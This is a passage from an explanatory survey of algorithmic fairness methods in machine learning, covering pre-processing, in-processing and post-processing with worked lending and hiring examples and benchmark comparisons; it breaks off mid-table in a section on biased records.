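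A small artificial example shows how adversarial training differs from deleting the attribute. The data contain a binary attribute $r$ and a measurement $u$ that tends to be higher when $r$ is 1. An ordinary logistic model based its prediction on $0.7u + 0.7r$. Deleting $r$ would leave $u$ as a stand-in for it. With the adversary, the model learned roughly $0.6u - 0.6r + 0.6$. The negative weight on $r$ cancels the difference in $u$ between the groups.

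Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell also applied the method to word analogies. For "he is to she as doctor is to", the ordinary model's closest answers included "nanny", "fiancée" and "maid". After adversarial training, the closest answers were mostly medical, such as "obstetrician" and "surgeon", though "nurse" still came first.

Their main test used US census data, with sex as the protected attribute and equalized odds as the target. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates for men and women became nearly equal.

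| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners correctly identified | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| Others wrongly labelled high earners | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

The true positive rates became more equal almost entirely through levelling down, because the model identified fewer high-earning men.

In theory, the predictor satisfies demographic parity exactly if the best possible adversary gains nothing from seeing its output. An adversary limited to linear relationships can rule out only linear ones. The proof that training reaches this point also relies on mathematical conditions that, the paper acknowledges, most neural networks do not meet. In practice, early attempts got stuck on models closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. The team had to raise $\alpha$ gradually while reducing the size of the training steps,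 and they call the method "hard to get right and often touchy".

### What a late correction can lose

Both methods take more work than moving a threshold. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) provides the main argument that this work can be necessary. It presents a constructed case in which post-processing does no better than a coin flip, although an accurate and fair rule exists.

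Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and half of them would repay. The protected attribute $A$ matches the outcome 90% of the time, with 90% of repayers in group 1 and 90% of defaulters in group 0. Another feature $X$, say steady employment, matches the outcome 80% of the time. Among people with the same outcome, $A$ and $X$ are independent.

| Group ($A$) | Steady employment ($X$) | Repay | Default | Probability of repayment |
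|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 360 | 10 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 40 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 90 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 360 | 0.03 |

A model that can only answer yes or no makes the fewest errors by copying $A$. It approves everyone in group 1, rejects everyone in group 0, and is wrong about 100 people. Employment never changes its answer, because applicants in group 1 will probably repay even without steady work and applicants in group 0 will probably default even with it.

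Now the bank corrects these decisions to satisfy equalized odds. Everyone in a group has the same decision, so the correction cannot separate that group's repayers from its defaulters. The bank can only give every member of a group the same chance of a loan, and equalized odds then requires the same chance in both groups. Whatever that chance is, the expected number of errors is 500. Copying $X$ would have satisfied equalized odds with only 200 errors, because it approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group. Training under a fairness constraint could have found that rule.

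But post-processing can find it too if the bank has the full scores in the last column. Thresholds of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 approve exactly the people with steady employment. The late correction failed because it used only the yes-or-no decisions, which don't distinguish 0.97 from 0.69 or 0.31 from 0.03.

Woodworth and colleagues accept that correcting Bayes optimal scores works, as Hardt and colleagues had proved. Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, take the example as a reason to correct scores instead of decisions. A bank can often do this easily by storing the model's scores. Exceptions include models trained with the hinge loss, a common objective for support-vector machines, because the best predictor under that loss also copies $A$.

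Intervening in training and adjusting outputs can reach the same result if the probability estimates are good enough. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive one formula for the most accurate classifier under several fairness measures. For demographic parity, the formula adjusts each outcome's probability according to how much more or less likely than average the person is to belong to each group. They approximate this classifier in two ways, by using a version of the reductions approach during training and by adjusting a finished model's probabilities. They prove that both methods converge on the same Pareto frontier, the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness.

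### When the model is too simple

Keeping the scores does not help if the model is too simple to use both features. A bank may want a very short scorecard, or may have too little data to fit a complex model. Suppose the bank trains a linear model that can use only one feature, with squared loss, which rewards accurate probabilities. The best such model is $0.8A + 0.1$, which gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.9 and everyone in group 0 a score of 0.1.

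These scores are calibrated, and their squared loss is only 0.09. But they still depend only on group membership, so correcting them for equalized odds gives everyone a score of 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.25. The fair alternative $0.6X + 0.2$ also uses one feature and has a loss of 0.16. The bank can find it only by considering fairness while choosing the feature.

The same thing can happen when a model may use both features but has a limit on its total weight, a common safeguard against fitting noise. With a limit of 0.3, the most accurate model puts all its weight on $A$. Putting it all on $X$ instead would give a fair score with a loss of about 0.18, while correcting the original model gives a loss of 0.25, as before. The bank could avoid this by allowing a richer model, but Woodworth and colleagues argue that anyone learning from finite data has to restrict the model somehow.

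Globus-Harris and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the training without imposing the final fairness measure. They require the score to be multicalibrated, which means correct on average within many overlapping categories of people. These categories include each protected group and, for each model in a chosen class, the people that model would approve. The score $0.9$ for group 1 fails this test because 97% of the group's members with steady employment repay, but only 69% of the others do. Multicalibration therefore requires different scores for these two sets of people, which restores the information that the later correction needs.

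Post-processing a multicalibrated score can provably match the accuracy of the best fair model in the chosen class. Producing the score takes about as much data and computation as solving one fairness problem directly, but the bank can then reuse it for many constraints. Training for one fairness measure can destroy information that the bank would need if it later relaxed or replaced that measure. This weakens the case for constraining the model during training, although the bank still needs control of the training to produce a multicalibrated score.

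It is unclear how often simple models cause this failure in practice. Cruz and Hardt found no sign of Woodworth's counterexamples in their tests on census data. They suggest that the usual methods for tabular data already produce scores close to Bayes optimal. They did not test images or text, where their explanation may not hold.

### Combining the stages

Woodworth and colleagues keep post-processing as the second step of their own procedure. The bank splits its training data in half, trains a model on the first half under an approximate equalized-odds constraint, then uses the second half to correct the remaining gap with randomized changes to the decisions.

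The second step helps because a model that is fair on its training data may be less fair to new applicants, a risk that grows with the complexity of the models under consideration. The correction sets only four probabilities, so it can fit little noise. Training first limits how much error the correction adds. If the trained model's error rates differ between groups by at most 2 percentage points, removing the gap raises the overall error rate by at most 2 points.

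The amount of data needed depends on the rarest combination of group and outcome. In the example, repayers in group 0 are only 5% of applicants. The paper's guarantee requires about 207,000 records to distinguish, with 95% confidence, a model with no gap from one with a gap of at least 10 points. A bank might need far fewer in practice, because the guarantee covers the worst case.

Computation is a harder obstacle. Woodworth and colleagues prove, under an assumption from complexity theory, that finding a nearly optimal linear rule with approximately equal error rates can take exponential time. The reductions approach avoids this result only by assuming that software can solve the training problem in each round, but real software often finds only approximate solutions. Woodworth and colleagues therefore propose a weaker criterion that constrains only the correlations between score, group and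 outcome. They show that, for linear models that can use every feature, training with squared loss and correcting afterwards satisfies this criterion as accurately as building it into training.

Ţifrea and colleagues combine the stages differently, by giving the correction access to the applicant's whole file. They add a second, usually much simpler model $T$ to the finished one:

$$f_{\text{fair}}(x) = f_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x).$$

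They train $T$ to reduce a fairness penalty taken from an in-processing method while changing the original scores as little as possible. Because $T$ also takes the file as input, it can use facts that the first model did not use. In the one-feature example, adding $0.6X - 0.8A + 0.1$ to the unfair score $0.8A + 0.1$ gives the fair score $0.6X + 0.2$.

Ţifrea and colleagues prove that, for generalized linear models (a family that includes logistic regression), this approach has the same solutions as training with the penalty from the start. The evidence for other models is experimental. The method worked better than its in-processing counterparts when few records included people's groups, and it doesn't need to know a person's group at decision time. It does need the files behind the scores, so it would not help a bank that has bought only the scores.

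A bank may also want to change the balance between fairness and accuracy after deployment, for instance because a regulator tightens its rules. A model trained for one balance would usually need retraining. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) instead describes a way to train a model so that later changes to its thresholds will work well.

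Suppose strict demographic parity requires a threshold of 0.7 for one group, while the most accurate threshold is 0.5. The bank refuses people who score between 0.5 and 0.7, although they would probably repay. If it relaxes the rule slightly, it can approve some of them, starting with the highest scores. Each approval at 0.69 adds 0.38 correct decisions on average (0.69 minus the 0.31 chance of default), but an approval at 0.55 adds only 0.10. Relaxing the rule therefore regains more accuracy when these people's scores cluster near 0.7.

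Sakata and Fukuchi train one part of the model to transform people's features so that the scores cluster in this way, and another part to predict the outcome accurately from the transformed features. The bank can then choose any level of fairness by moving the thresholds. On a summary measure of accuracy and fairness, the method beat a standard post-processing method on all four datasets they tried, one in-processing method on three, and another on two. They tested only demographic parity, with two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. They leave equalized odds, the measure in Woodworth's counterexample, for future work.

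## The case for acting earlier, on the data and the choice of target

Changing the training method or the outputs leaves the training data as it is. A developer who thinks the data is the problem can repair it first and then train a model in the usual way. Some critics argue that even repairing the data comes too late, because the choices that matter most are what to predict, whose data to collect and what an institution does with the predictions.

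### Repairing the records

Suppose a firm has records of 50 men and 50 women who applied for jobs. It hired 30 of the men and 10 of the women, so a model that learns from these records will tend to favour men. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, explain how reweighing sets the weight for each combination of sex $s$ and outcome $y$:

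$$W(s,y) = \frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)}.$$

Each record's weight is the share of records that would have the same sex and hiring outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. Half the applicants are men and the firm hired 40% of all applicants, so hired men would make up 20% of the records if sex and hiring were unrelated. They actually make up 30%, so each of their records gets a weight of 0.67.

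| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, hired | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Men, rejected | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Women, hired | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Women, rejected | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

Both groups now have a weighted hiring rate of 40%. In training, a mistake about a hired woman counts three times as much as a mistake about a hired man.

For learning methods that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and drop others until the four totals match the last column. They also describe "massaging", which changes the recorded outcomes. Here it would relabel ten rejected women as hired and ten hired men as rejected, choosing people whose scores from a preliminary model are borderline. Massaging is more intrusive because it falsifies records. But on US census data, massaging and a form of sampling that targets borderline cases generally gave a better balance of accuracy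 and equality than reweighing. With one type of model, the targeted sampling cut the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points.

Part of the gap remained because these methods balance the training records, not the model's decisions. Suppose the firm had hired everyone with five years' experience and nobody else. A model trained on the weighted records would learn the same rule and again choose 60% of the men and 20% of the women. Weights can change what the model learns only where similar applicants had different outcomes.

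The disparate impact remover, which Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, changes the facts about each applicant and leaves the outcomes alone. The paper illustrates it with invented test scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The remover finds each person's rank within their own group and then gives everyone at that rank the same new score:

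$$\bar y = F_A^{-1}\big(F_x(y)\big).$$

Here $F_x(y)$ is the share of group $x$ that scores $y$ or less, and $F_A^{-1}(u)$ is the median of the groups' scores at rank $u$, which for two groups is the midpoint. A man who scores 500 and a woman who scores 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive a repaired score of 625. The repaired score contains no information about sex, but people keep their order within each group.

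This repair treats every difference between the groups as bias. If the higher-scoring women would do the job better, the new scores hide that. A developer can limit the loss with a partial repair, which moves each score part of the way. Moving the scores halfway would give the man 562.5 and the woman 687.5.

The remover has two other weaknesses. It works only on features with a natural order, so Feldman and colleagues dropped unordered ones from their data before training. It also repairs one feature at a time, so combinations of features can still reveal a person's group. For example, if education and experience rise together among men but not among women, each repaired feature will look the same for both sexes, but the two together will still help identify a person's sex.

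Learned fair representations avoid the second weakness by replacing the whole file. In the method of Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), from *Learning Fair Representations*, the computer invents a small set of prototypes, or typical applicants. It then describes each real applicant only by their probability of belonging to each prototype, which is higher for prototypes that resemble them. Training adjusts the prototypes to minimize

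$$L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y.$$

$L_z$ measures how far the two groups differ in their average probability for each prototype. $L_x$ is the error in reconstructing the original files from the prototypes, and $L_y$ is the error in predicting the outcome. The developer sets the three weights $A$. If $L_z$ is zero, any score that is a weighted sum of the prototype probabilities has the same average in both groups.

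This method loses detail about individuals. Two applicants who resemble the same prototypes become nearly indistinguishable, even if one has a rare and useful qualification. An applicant who asks why they were refused would get an explanation based on prototypes rather than their experience or grades. And because only the group averages have to match, a more complex model may still be able to predict which group an applicant belongs to.

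### One repair for many models

Repairing data makes most sense when whoever holds the data doesn't build the models. An employment agency might share its records with twenty firms, each of which trains its own model. If the agency repairs the records before releasing them, it doesn't have to rely on the firms being able and willing to correct their models.

Feldman and colleagues offer such an agency a test that covers every later model. They start from a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a sign of disparate impact. In US law, disparate impact means that a neutral practice burdens a protected group more, without sufficient justification. Suppose a model selects 20% of women and 25% of men, exactly at the 80% limit. Someone who saw only these decisions, and guessed that everyone selected was a man and everyone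 else a woman, would be wrong about 75% of the men and 20% of the women, an average of 47.5%.

If a model selected 20% of women and broke the guideline, its decisions could be used to guess sex with an average error below 47.5%. So if nobody can guess sex from the records with an average error of 47.5% or less, no model that selects 20% of women from those records can break the guideline. In general, the limit is $1/2 - \beta/8$, where $\beta$ is the selection rate in the disadvantaged group. The agency can apply this test without seeing the models or knowing what they will predict. But it can only try the best guessing methods it has, and a better one might succeed where they failed.

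Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, argue that removing all traces of the group from the data removes more than fairness requires. A prediction uses only some of the information in the data, so it can be unrelated to sex even when the data is not. They prove that a prediction can never depend on the protected attribute more strongly than the data does, by a measure that captures any kind of statistical relationship. Making the data independent of the attribute therefore guarantees fair predictions, but may destroy useful information that would have done no harm.

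Sohn and colleagues instead train two neural networks together. A converter alters the records, within a limit on how far each feature may move, and a stand-in model learns from the altered records. The converter is penalized when the stand-in's predictions are wrong or depend on the protected attribute. Because the stand-in is trained only for accuracy, the converter has to make the data itself fairer, which can benefit other models too. Sohn and colleagues derive conditions under which this works. The stand-in must be flexible enough to imitate the later model, both must be accurate, and the later model's output must not jump when its input changes slightly.

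The experiments covered five kinds of model on three sets of US census data. The proposed method generally gave a slightly better balance of accuracy and fairness than other pre-processing methods. Reweighing did well with gradient boosting but worse with the other four kinds of model. Results varied more between models when gradient boosting was included, as the theory predicts, because its outputs change in jumps.

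An experiment on photographs of faces showed that a repair fitted to one model can fail to carry over to another. An earlier method, which alters images to suit one finished model, made that model fairer but did not meaningfully improve a smaller model trained on the altered images. The new method improved both models by changing what the pictures showed. In a smile-detection task, it made the women in the pictures smile less and the men smile more, and the gap in predicted smiles between women and men shrank from 13 to 8 percentage points.

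In a comparison that included the reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues, in-processing still gave slightly better combinations of accuracy and fairness than the new method. Sohn and colleagues find this unsurprising, because in-processing adjusts the decision-making model itself. They argue for pre-processing because some organisations run old systems that nobody can modify, and some data owners can't trust the people who will use their data.

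But the data owner must supply the converter along with the repaired records, because the method assumes that new applicants' files will go through it too. Every firm must then use the converter on each applicant, which requires the applicant's protected attribute. Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that this could complicate sharing. The disparate impact remover has the same drawback, since it ranks people within their group. Reweighing needs the attribute only in training, which is a good reason to prefer it when a firm may not ask applicants for their race or sex.

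### Balanced records can still be wrong

If the firm rejected good applicants because they were women, balancing the totals doesn't correct the record of any particular woman. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, using an earlier field experiment on age discrimination. Researchers had sent 40,208 fictitious résumés, designed to show similar qualifications but different ages, to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of the applicants aged around 30 and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones. Because the résumés were otherwise comparable, the difference can be put down to discrimination.

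Sariola and colleagues balanced the data with a common form of resampling. They randomly deleted records of older applicants who got no callback until both age groups had the same callback rate, then trained models to predict callbacks. They measured fairness by comparing the age groups' false positive rates, where a false positive is an undeserved callback.

A random forest seemed to favour older applicants by about 3 percentage points when judged against the employers' actual decisions, but it favoured younger applicants by about 4 points when judged against labels corrected for age bias. For a neural network, the gap on corrected labels was 9.5 points. The resampling had made the callback rates equal, but the data still recorded capable older applicants as rejections where employers had turned them down for their age. A model could learn to repeat those rejections, and a test against the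 employers' decisions would count them as correct.

To correct the labels, Sariola and colleagues estimated how much each applicant's chances would change if only their age were different. They removed callbacks from some younger applicants and gave callbacks to some older ones until the rates were equal. Correcting the training labels this way as well cut the random forest's gap from 4.2 points to 1.7.

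The study's evidence for its correction is weaker than its evidence of the problem. The same procedure corrected both the training labels and the test labels, which may make the result look better than it is, and nobody knows which applicants deserved a callback. The published algorithm also relabels the older applicants with the smallest estimated effect of age, though the accompanying explanation implies that it should relabel those with the largest. This may be a misprint. The study used only one dataset and did not test reweighing, but the same objection probably applies to reweighing, which balances the same totals and also leaves individual labels unchanged.

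Employers can rarely run an experiment like this on their own hiring. Without one, a difference in callback rates could reflect discrimination, real differences between the applicants, or both. Kamiran and Calders recognized this problem in 2011. They measured accuracy against the original labels but conceded that this choice is debatable if a biased process produced those labels.

### Predicting the wrong thing

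Even perfectly recorded data can mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. The best-known example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied a tool that US health systems used to choose patients for an extra-care programme. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the tool predicted the cost of each patient's care.

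Cost is a poor stand-in for need when some patients have less access to care. At the hospital in the study, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Only 17.7% of the patients above the threshold were Black. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

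An audit using standard fairness measures could easily have missed this. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the tool was close to calibrated for the outcome it predicted. A hospital could have enrolled more Black patients by lowering their threshold, but the tool would still have ranked patients by expected cost, so a very ill person who rarely saw a doctor would have stayed near the bottom of the list.

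Obermeyer and colleagues greatly reduced racial bias by changing what the model was trained to predict, without adding a fairness constraint. When they trained a model to predict cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. When they trained one on the same patients to predict the number of active chronic conditions, 26.7% were. They also worked with the tool's manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Measures of health are imperfect targets too, because a patient with poor access to care may have conditions that no doctor has recorded.

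This is the strongest evidence for acting early, because reweighing the cost records, constraining the training or moving the thresholds would all have left the tool predicting cost.

### Looking beyond the model

In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) argue that developers should routinely search for such causes. The "pipeline" is the whole sequence of choices behind a model, from whether to build one at all, through defining the problem, collecting data, training and testing, to deployment. When a model treats groups unequally, they recommend that the team list the choices that might be responsible, try alternatives and test again. Their survey of fairness research found that most work concerned training, while few papers dealt with defining the problem or monitoring a model in use.

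They acknowledge how hard the search is. In one exercise, 37 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course heard a lecture on the pipeline and then tried to explain a harm in a field of their choice. Many could not connect the harm to a plausible cause. One group considered a child-welfare tool that disadvantaged Black families and blamed its use of only three race categories, though nothing suggested how that could produce the disparity. Several teams attributed the harm to "biased data" and proposed collecting more data.

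Professionals can struggle too. In 2020 the lender Upstart agreed to let a civil-rights law firm investigate its model for racial discrimination. The investigators looked for a less discriminatory version by training models on many different combinations of features. They found one, though it performed somewhat worse, and by then Upstart had updated its model. Black and colleagues think that tools for locating the source of the disparity might have shortened the search. Those tools mostly don't exist yet, so the pipeline-aware approach is for now a research agenda, while the three kinds of correction are available as software.

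Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, make a deeper criticism that applies to all three kinds. They use a distinction from political philosophy: ideal theorists describe a perfectly just world and try to close the gap between it and ours, while non-ideal theorists start with an actual injustice and ask what caused it, what would help and who ought to act. Fairness research mostly follows the ideal approach, because it picks a form of equality between groups and adjusts an algorithm to achieve it.

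Closing a measured gap between groups can go wrong in several ways. A parole judge who refuses every prisoner satisfies any test of equality between groups, yet wrongs each prisoner who deserved release. Closing a gap without understanding its cause can also make matters worse. Even if race would not matter in an ideal society, ending race-conscious policies may not bring that society closer, because some of them exist to repair past injustice. Measuring a gap also doesn't establish who should fix it. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing all confine the remedy to the algorithm. Correcting the data instead of the outputs doesn't address that objection.

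Labour markets show why the wider setting matters. Employers can't observe ability directly, so they judge workers by imperfect signals of training and by the group they belong to. If they expect less of one group, its members have less reason to invest in training, and the low expectations come true. Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, argue that checking the fairness of one decision at a time often cannot break this cycle. They still propose a constraint on hiring, but they design it around how the labour market responds over time.

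Developers can reply to these critics that they often control only the model. A company that sells credit scores can't raise wages or reform schools. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a seven-stage hiring process at Barcelona's public employment agency, found that even an organisation in the middle of the process may see little of it. The agency had no record of which keywords its staff had used to search for candidates, or of why they left people off a shortlist. Employers made the final choice and didn't tell the agency whom they hired.

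The reply is partly right. Someone who can only change thresholds may still do some good by changing them, and Fazelpour and Lipton's own question about who should act has to take account of what each party can do. But developers usually have some say over what their model predicts, and the manufacturer of the health tool could change its target without reforming American healthcare. A developer who has no influence over the target can at least tell the client what the model predicts, so that a hospital does not mistake a forecast of costs for a forecast of need.

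## What each kind of correction costs in accuracy

A developer who has settled on a target and a fairness measure still has to choose whether to correct the data, the training or the outputs, and one consideration is how much each correction would reduce accuracy. Hundreds of papers have proposed changes to the data or the training that seemed to reduce accuracy less than adjusting thresholds afterwards (post-processing). Cruz and Hardt retested such methods on a large scale and concluded that earlier comparisons had often been unfair to post-processing.

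### Comparing methods on equal terms

One problem was that researchers held the methods to different fairness standards. Most pre-processing and in-processing methods leave some gap between the groups' error rates, while researchers usually apply post-processing so that it removes the gap entirely. Allowing even a small gap can preserve accuracy, as in the earlier lending example, so a training method can look more accurate than post-processing only because it leaves a gap. Cruz and Hardt dealt with this with a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap.

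The methods also started from different models. Suppose a researcher builds a fairness method on gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and does very well on tabular data, and compares it with thresholds on a simple logistic regression. The fairness method may score higher only because boosting predicts better. Data handling can also distort comparisons. Han, Chi and colleagues found in *FFB* (2023) that published accuracies on one popular census dataset varied by up to 17 percentage points between papers, which they attribute to differences in how researchers prepared and split the data.

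Cruz and Hardt's solution is "unprocessing", which recovers an unconstrained model from a fair one. The researcher keeps the fair model's scores but discards its decisions, then picks the threshold for each group that gives the fewest errors, ignoring fairness. Suppose training made a bank's model fairer mainly by raising group B's scores near the threshold by 0.2. Thresholds of 0.5 for group A and 0.7 for group B would then give roughly the same decisions as a model trained without the fairness constraint.

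This makes it possible to compare two models when neither is both more accurate and fairer. Suppose an ordinary model classifies 80% of applicants correctly and has a 20-point gap in error rates, while a fairness-trained model classifies 76% correctly and has a 5-point gap. If unprocessing raises the second model's accuracy only to 79%, the ordinary model has the more accurate scores. Cruz and Hardt hypothesize that the ordinary model will then be at least as accurate as the fairness-trained one when its thresholds are set for a 5-point gap.

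### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt ran their main tests on US census surveys. The models predicted people's income, employment, commuting time, public health insurance coverage or whether they had moved house, with race as the protected attribute. Cruz and Hardt ran these five tasks with four racial groups and again with two, then added a medical survey, for a total of 11 tasks on six datasets.

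They trained 1,000 models for each task, using 20 methods with 50 randomly chosen settings each. Four were ordinary models: gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 paired these with a fairness method. Two of the fairness methods were pre-processing methods: learned fair representations and a "correlation remover", which strips out correlations between the features and the protected attribute. Three were in-processing methods: the reductions approach with a random mixture of models, its single-model version, and a form of gradient boosting with fairness constraints.

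Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate one, regardless of fairness. They then set its group thresholds for a range of permitted gaps, from zero upward in steps of one percentage point, and compared the results with all the original models on data not used for training or selection.

On every task, adjusting the thresholds of this single model matched or beat every other method at every gap, within 95% confidence intervals. Among in-processing methods, the random mixture and the constrained gradient boosting came closest. Pre-processing did worst. Learned fair representations could make error rates nearly equal, but doing so greatly reduced accuracy.

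The finding is strong, but only for a fairly narrow set of conditions. All the data were tabular, and the goal was always equal error rates. The thresholds also require knowing each person's group when the decision is made. "Matched or beat" includes ties, so the experiment shows that no rival was measurably better. That result is expected, given the theorem that post-processing works well when scores are nearly Bayes optimal.

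Ten of the 11 tasks also reuse the same five census tasks, so they provide less independent evidence than 11 separate tasks would. When Cruz and Hardt kept only the two largest racial groups, the gap in error rates on two tasks was below one percentage point before any correction, so there was almost no gap for the methods to reduce. The medical survey was much smaller, with about 49,000 people, and its confidence intervals were wide.

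Intervening at the other stages can still be useful. With four racial groups, the most accurate underlying model came from a fairness method on three of the five census tasks. For predicting commuting time it was gradient boosting trained on data from the correlation remover, and for predicting moving house it was the single-model reductions approach. Unprocessing had undone the fairness of these models' decisions, so their remaining advantage was more accurate prediction. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computing time some fairness methods use may explain part of this advantage. In practice, it therefore makes sense to try many kinds of model, including fairness-trained ones, keep the one with the most accurate scores, and set the thresholds last.

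### What other benchmarks add

The other large comparisons don't contradict this result, but none repeats the full test. Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments on in-processing methods alone. They prepared the data identically for each method and varied how strongly it enforced fairness, so the comparison is reasonable within that stage. A penalty on the statistical dependence between predictions and the protected attribute, known as HSIC, gave the best overall balance of accuracy and fairness. Adversarial debiasing was hard to control, because turning up its fairness setting did not reliably produce a fairer model. The benchmark included no post-processing methods, so it can't show whether HSIC would beat changing the decision thresholds.

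Han and colleagues also checked whether popular datasets contain enough bias to test a fairness method. They judged three of Cruz and Hardt's five census tasks unsuitable for tests with two groups, which is another reason to put more weight on the tests with four groups.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared all three stages, using four pre-processing methods, five in-processing methods and Cruz and Hardt's thresholds. It set limits on unfairness and reported each method's best result within each limit, which solves the problem of unequal strictness. The comparison centred on neural networks but did not unprocess the models, so a method could still benefit from better underlying scores.

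One test on public health insurance required each group's rate of positive decisions to be within 10% of the overall rate, for sex, age and race separately. Only two methods met this requirement. Group thresholds were 77.5% accurate, close to the 78.8% of a model with no correction, while the reductions approach fell to 49.6%.

The order of the methods changed when Defrance and colleagues evaluated scores instead of decisions. They measured the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, which was 81.2% for the uncorrected model. One in-processing method stayed at 81.2% at every limit tested for demographic parity and equal opportunity, but the thresholds method dropped to between 68% and 70%. The thresholds method outputs only a yes or a no, which discards most of the ranking that this measure evaluates. That doesn't matter to a bank that only approves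 or refuses loans. A bank that also uses scores to set interest rates might do better with in-processing, or with a post-processing method that adjusts the scores, though the benchmark included no such post-processing method.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) study optimal classifiers for predictions with more than two possible outcomes. In theory, their in-processing and post-processing methods perform equally well. Their experiments do not show which stage works better, because the researchers compared each method only with others from the same stage. They also left out methods that use a person's group at decision time, such as Cruz and Hardt's thresholds. Their post-processing method has to estimate each person's likely group from other information, and errors in that estimate can reduce both accuracy and fairness.

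Zhang and colleagues tried combining the stages on two tabular datasets by training a model until its gap fell below a set level and then adjusting its outputs. The results were mostly between those of the two methods used separately, so a developer would usually have done better using the better method alone.

### Programmes with a fixed number of places

The choice of stage matters less if fairness barely reduces accuracy. Hardt and colleagues found in their credit-score study that fairness could cost a lender a substantial share of its profit. But Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani found hardly any loss of accuracy in four problems where an organisation had a fixed number of places to fill (*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, 2020).

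One model chose 500 people with a history of mental health needs for outreach in Johnson County, Kansas, to help keep them from returning to jail. The others chose apartment buildings in San José for safety inspections, students in El Salvador who might drop out, and school fundraising appeals that might fail. As in the Los Angeles project, the team set group thresholds that equalized recall (the true positive rate) without changing the number of places, then tested the thresholds on later data.

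Before the correction, recall in Kansas was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity among students in El Salvador reached 250%. The correction greatly reduced the disparities in all four problems, while the share of correct selections changed by no more than one percentage point.

The fixed number of places helps explain why. When a programme can reach only a small share of those in need, many people just below the threshold are almost as likely to need help as those just above it. Suppose a programme with 500 places replaces 40 people from one group with 40 from another. If those who lose their places have a 52% chance of needing help and those who gain them have a 48% chance, the programme would select, on average, 1.6 fewer people who need help, or 0.3% of its places.

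Rodolfa and colleagues expect correction to reduce accuracy more in programmes with more places, where thresholds may have to move further, and when the model predicts much less accurately for one group. When they varied the number of places in the Kansas data, they did not find larger losses with more places. But they equalized only recall, and a programme that also had to equalize false positive rates would probably lose more accuracy.

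The same team compared the stages on these four problems in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021). Resampling the training data often helped with the fundraising appeals and the students, depending on how the team did it, but failed in the other two. Searching through ordinary models for a fair one could greatly reduce accuracy, losing nearly half of the correct selections in the fundraising problem. Only methods with separate thresholds for each group consistently removed the disparities without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Adding thresholds also fixed the models that other methods had not, but those combinations were no more accurate than thresholds alone.

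The in-processing method reduced the disparities only slightly in three problems and made them worse in the fourth. The study was a poor test of in-processing, as Lamba and colleagues acknowledge. The method equalizes errors at a model's usual threshold, around 0.5, but the programmes needed a much higher one to select only the most urgent cases. An agency with a fixed number of places has good reason to adjust thresholds instead, but the study doesn't show that training methods would fail where the usual threshold applies.

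### When the records are biased

All these studies count a decision as a mistake if it disagrees with the recorded outcome. If the records are biased, some of a fairer model's correct decisions may be counted as mistakes. *Unlocking fairness* (Wick and colleagues, 2019), which included experiments on synthetic data, questioned the supposed trade-off on these grounds. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proved that training on biased data with a fairness constraint can sometimes produce the rule that is most accurate in the real world.

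Suppose a firm has 800 workers from group A and 200 from group B, and half of each group are good at the job. The best possible hiring rule is right 80% of the time in both groups. The firm trains a model on a manager's ratings, but the manager has wrongly rated half of group B's good workers as poor.

| | Rated good | Rated poor |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, best rule would hire | 320 | 80 |
| Group A, best rule would reject | 80 | 320 |
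| Group B, best rule would hire | 40 (really 80) | 60 (really 20) |
| Group B, best rule would reject | 10 (really 20) | 90 (really 80) |

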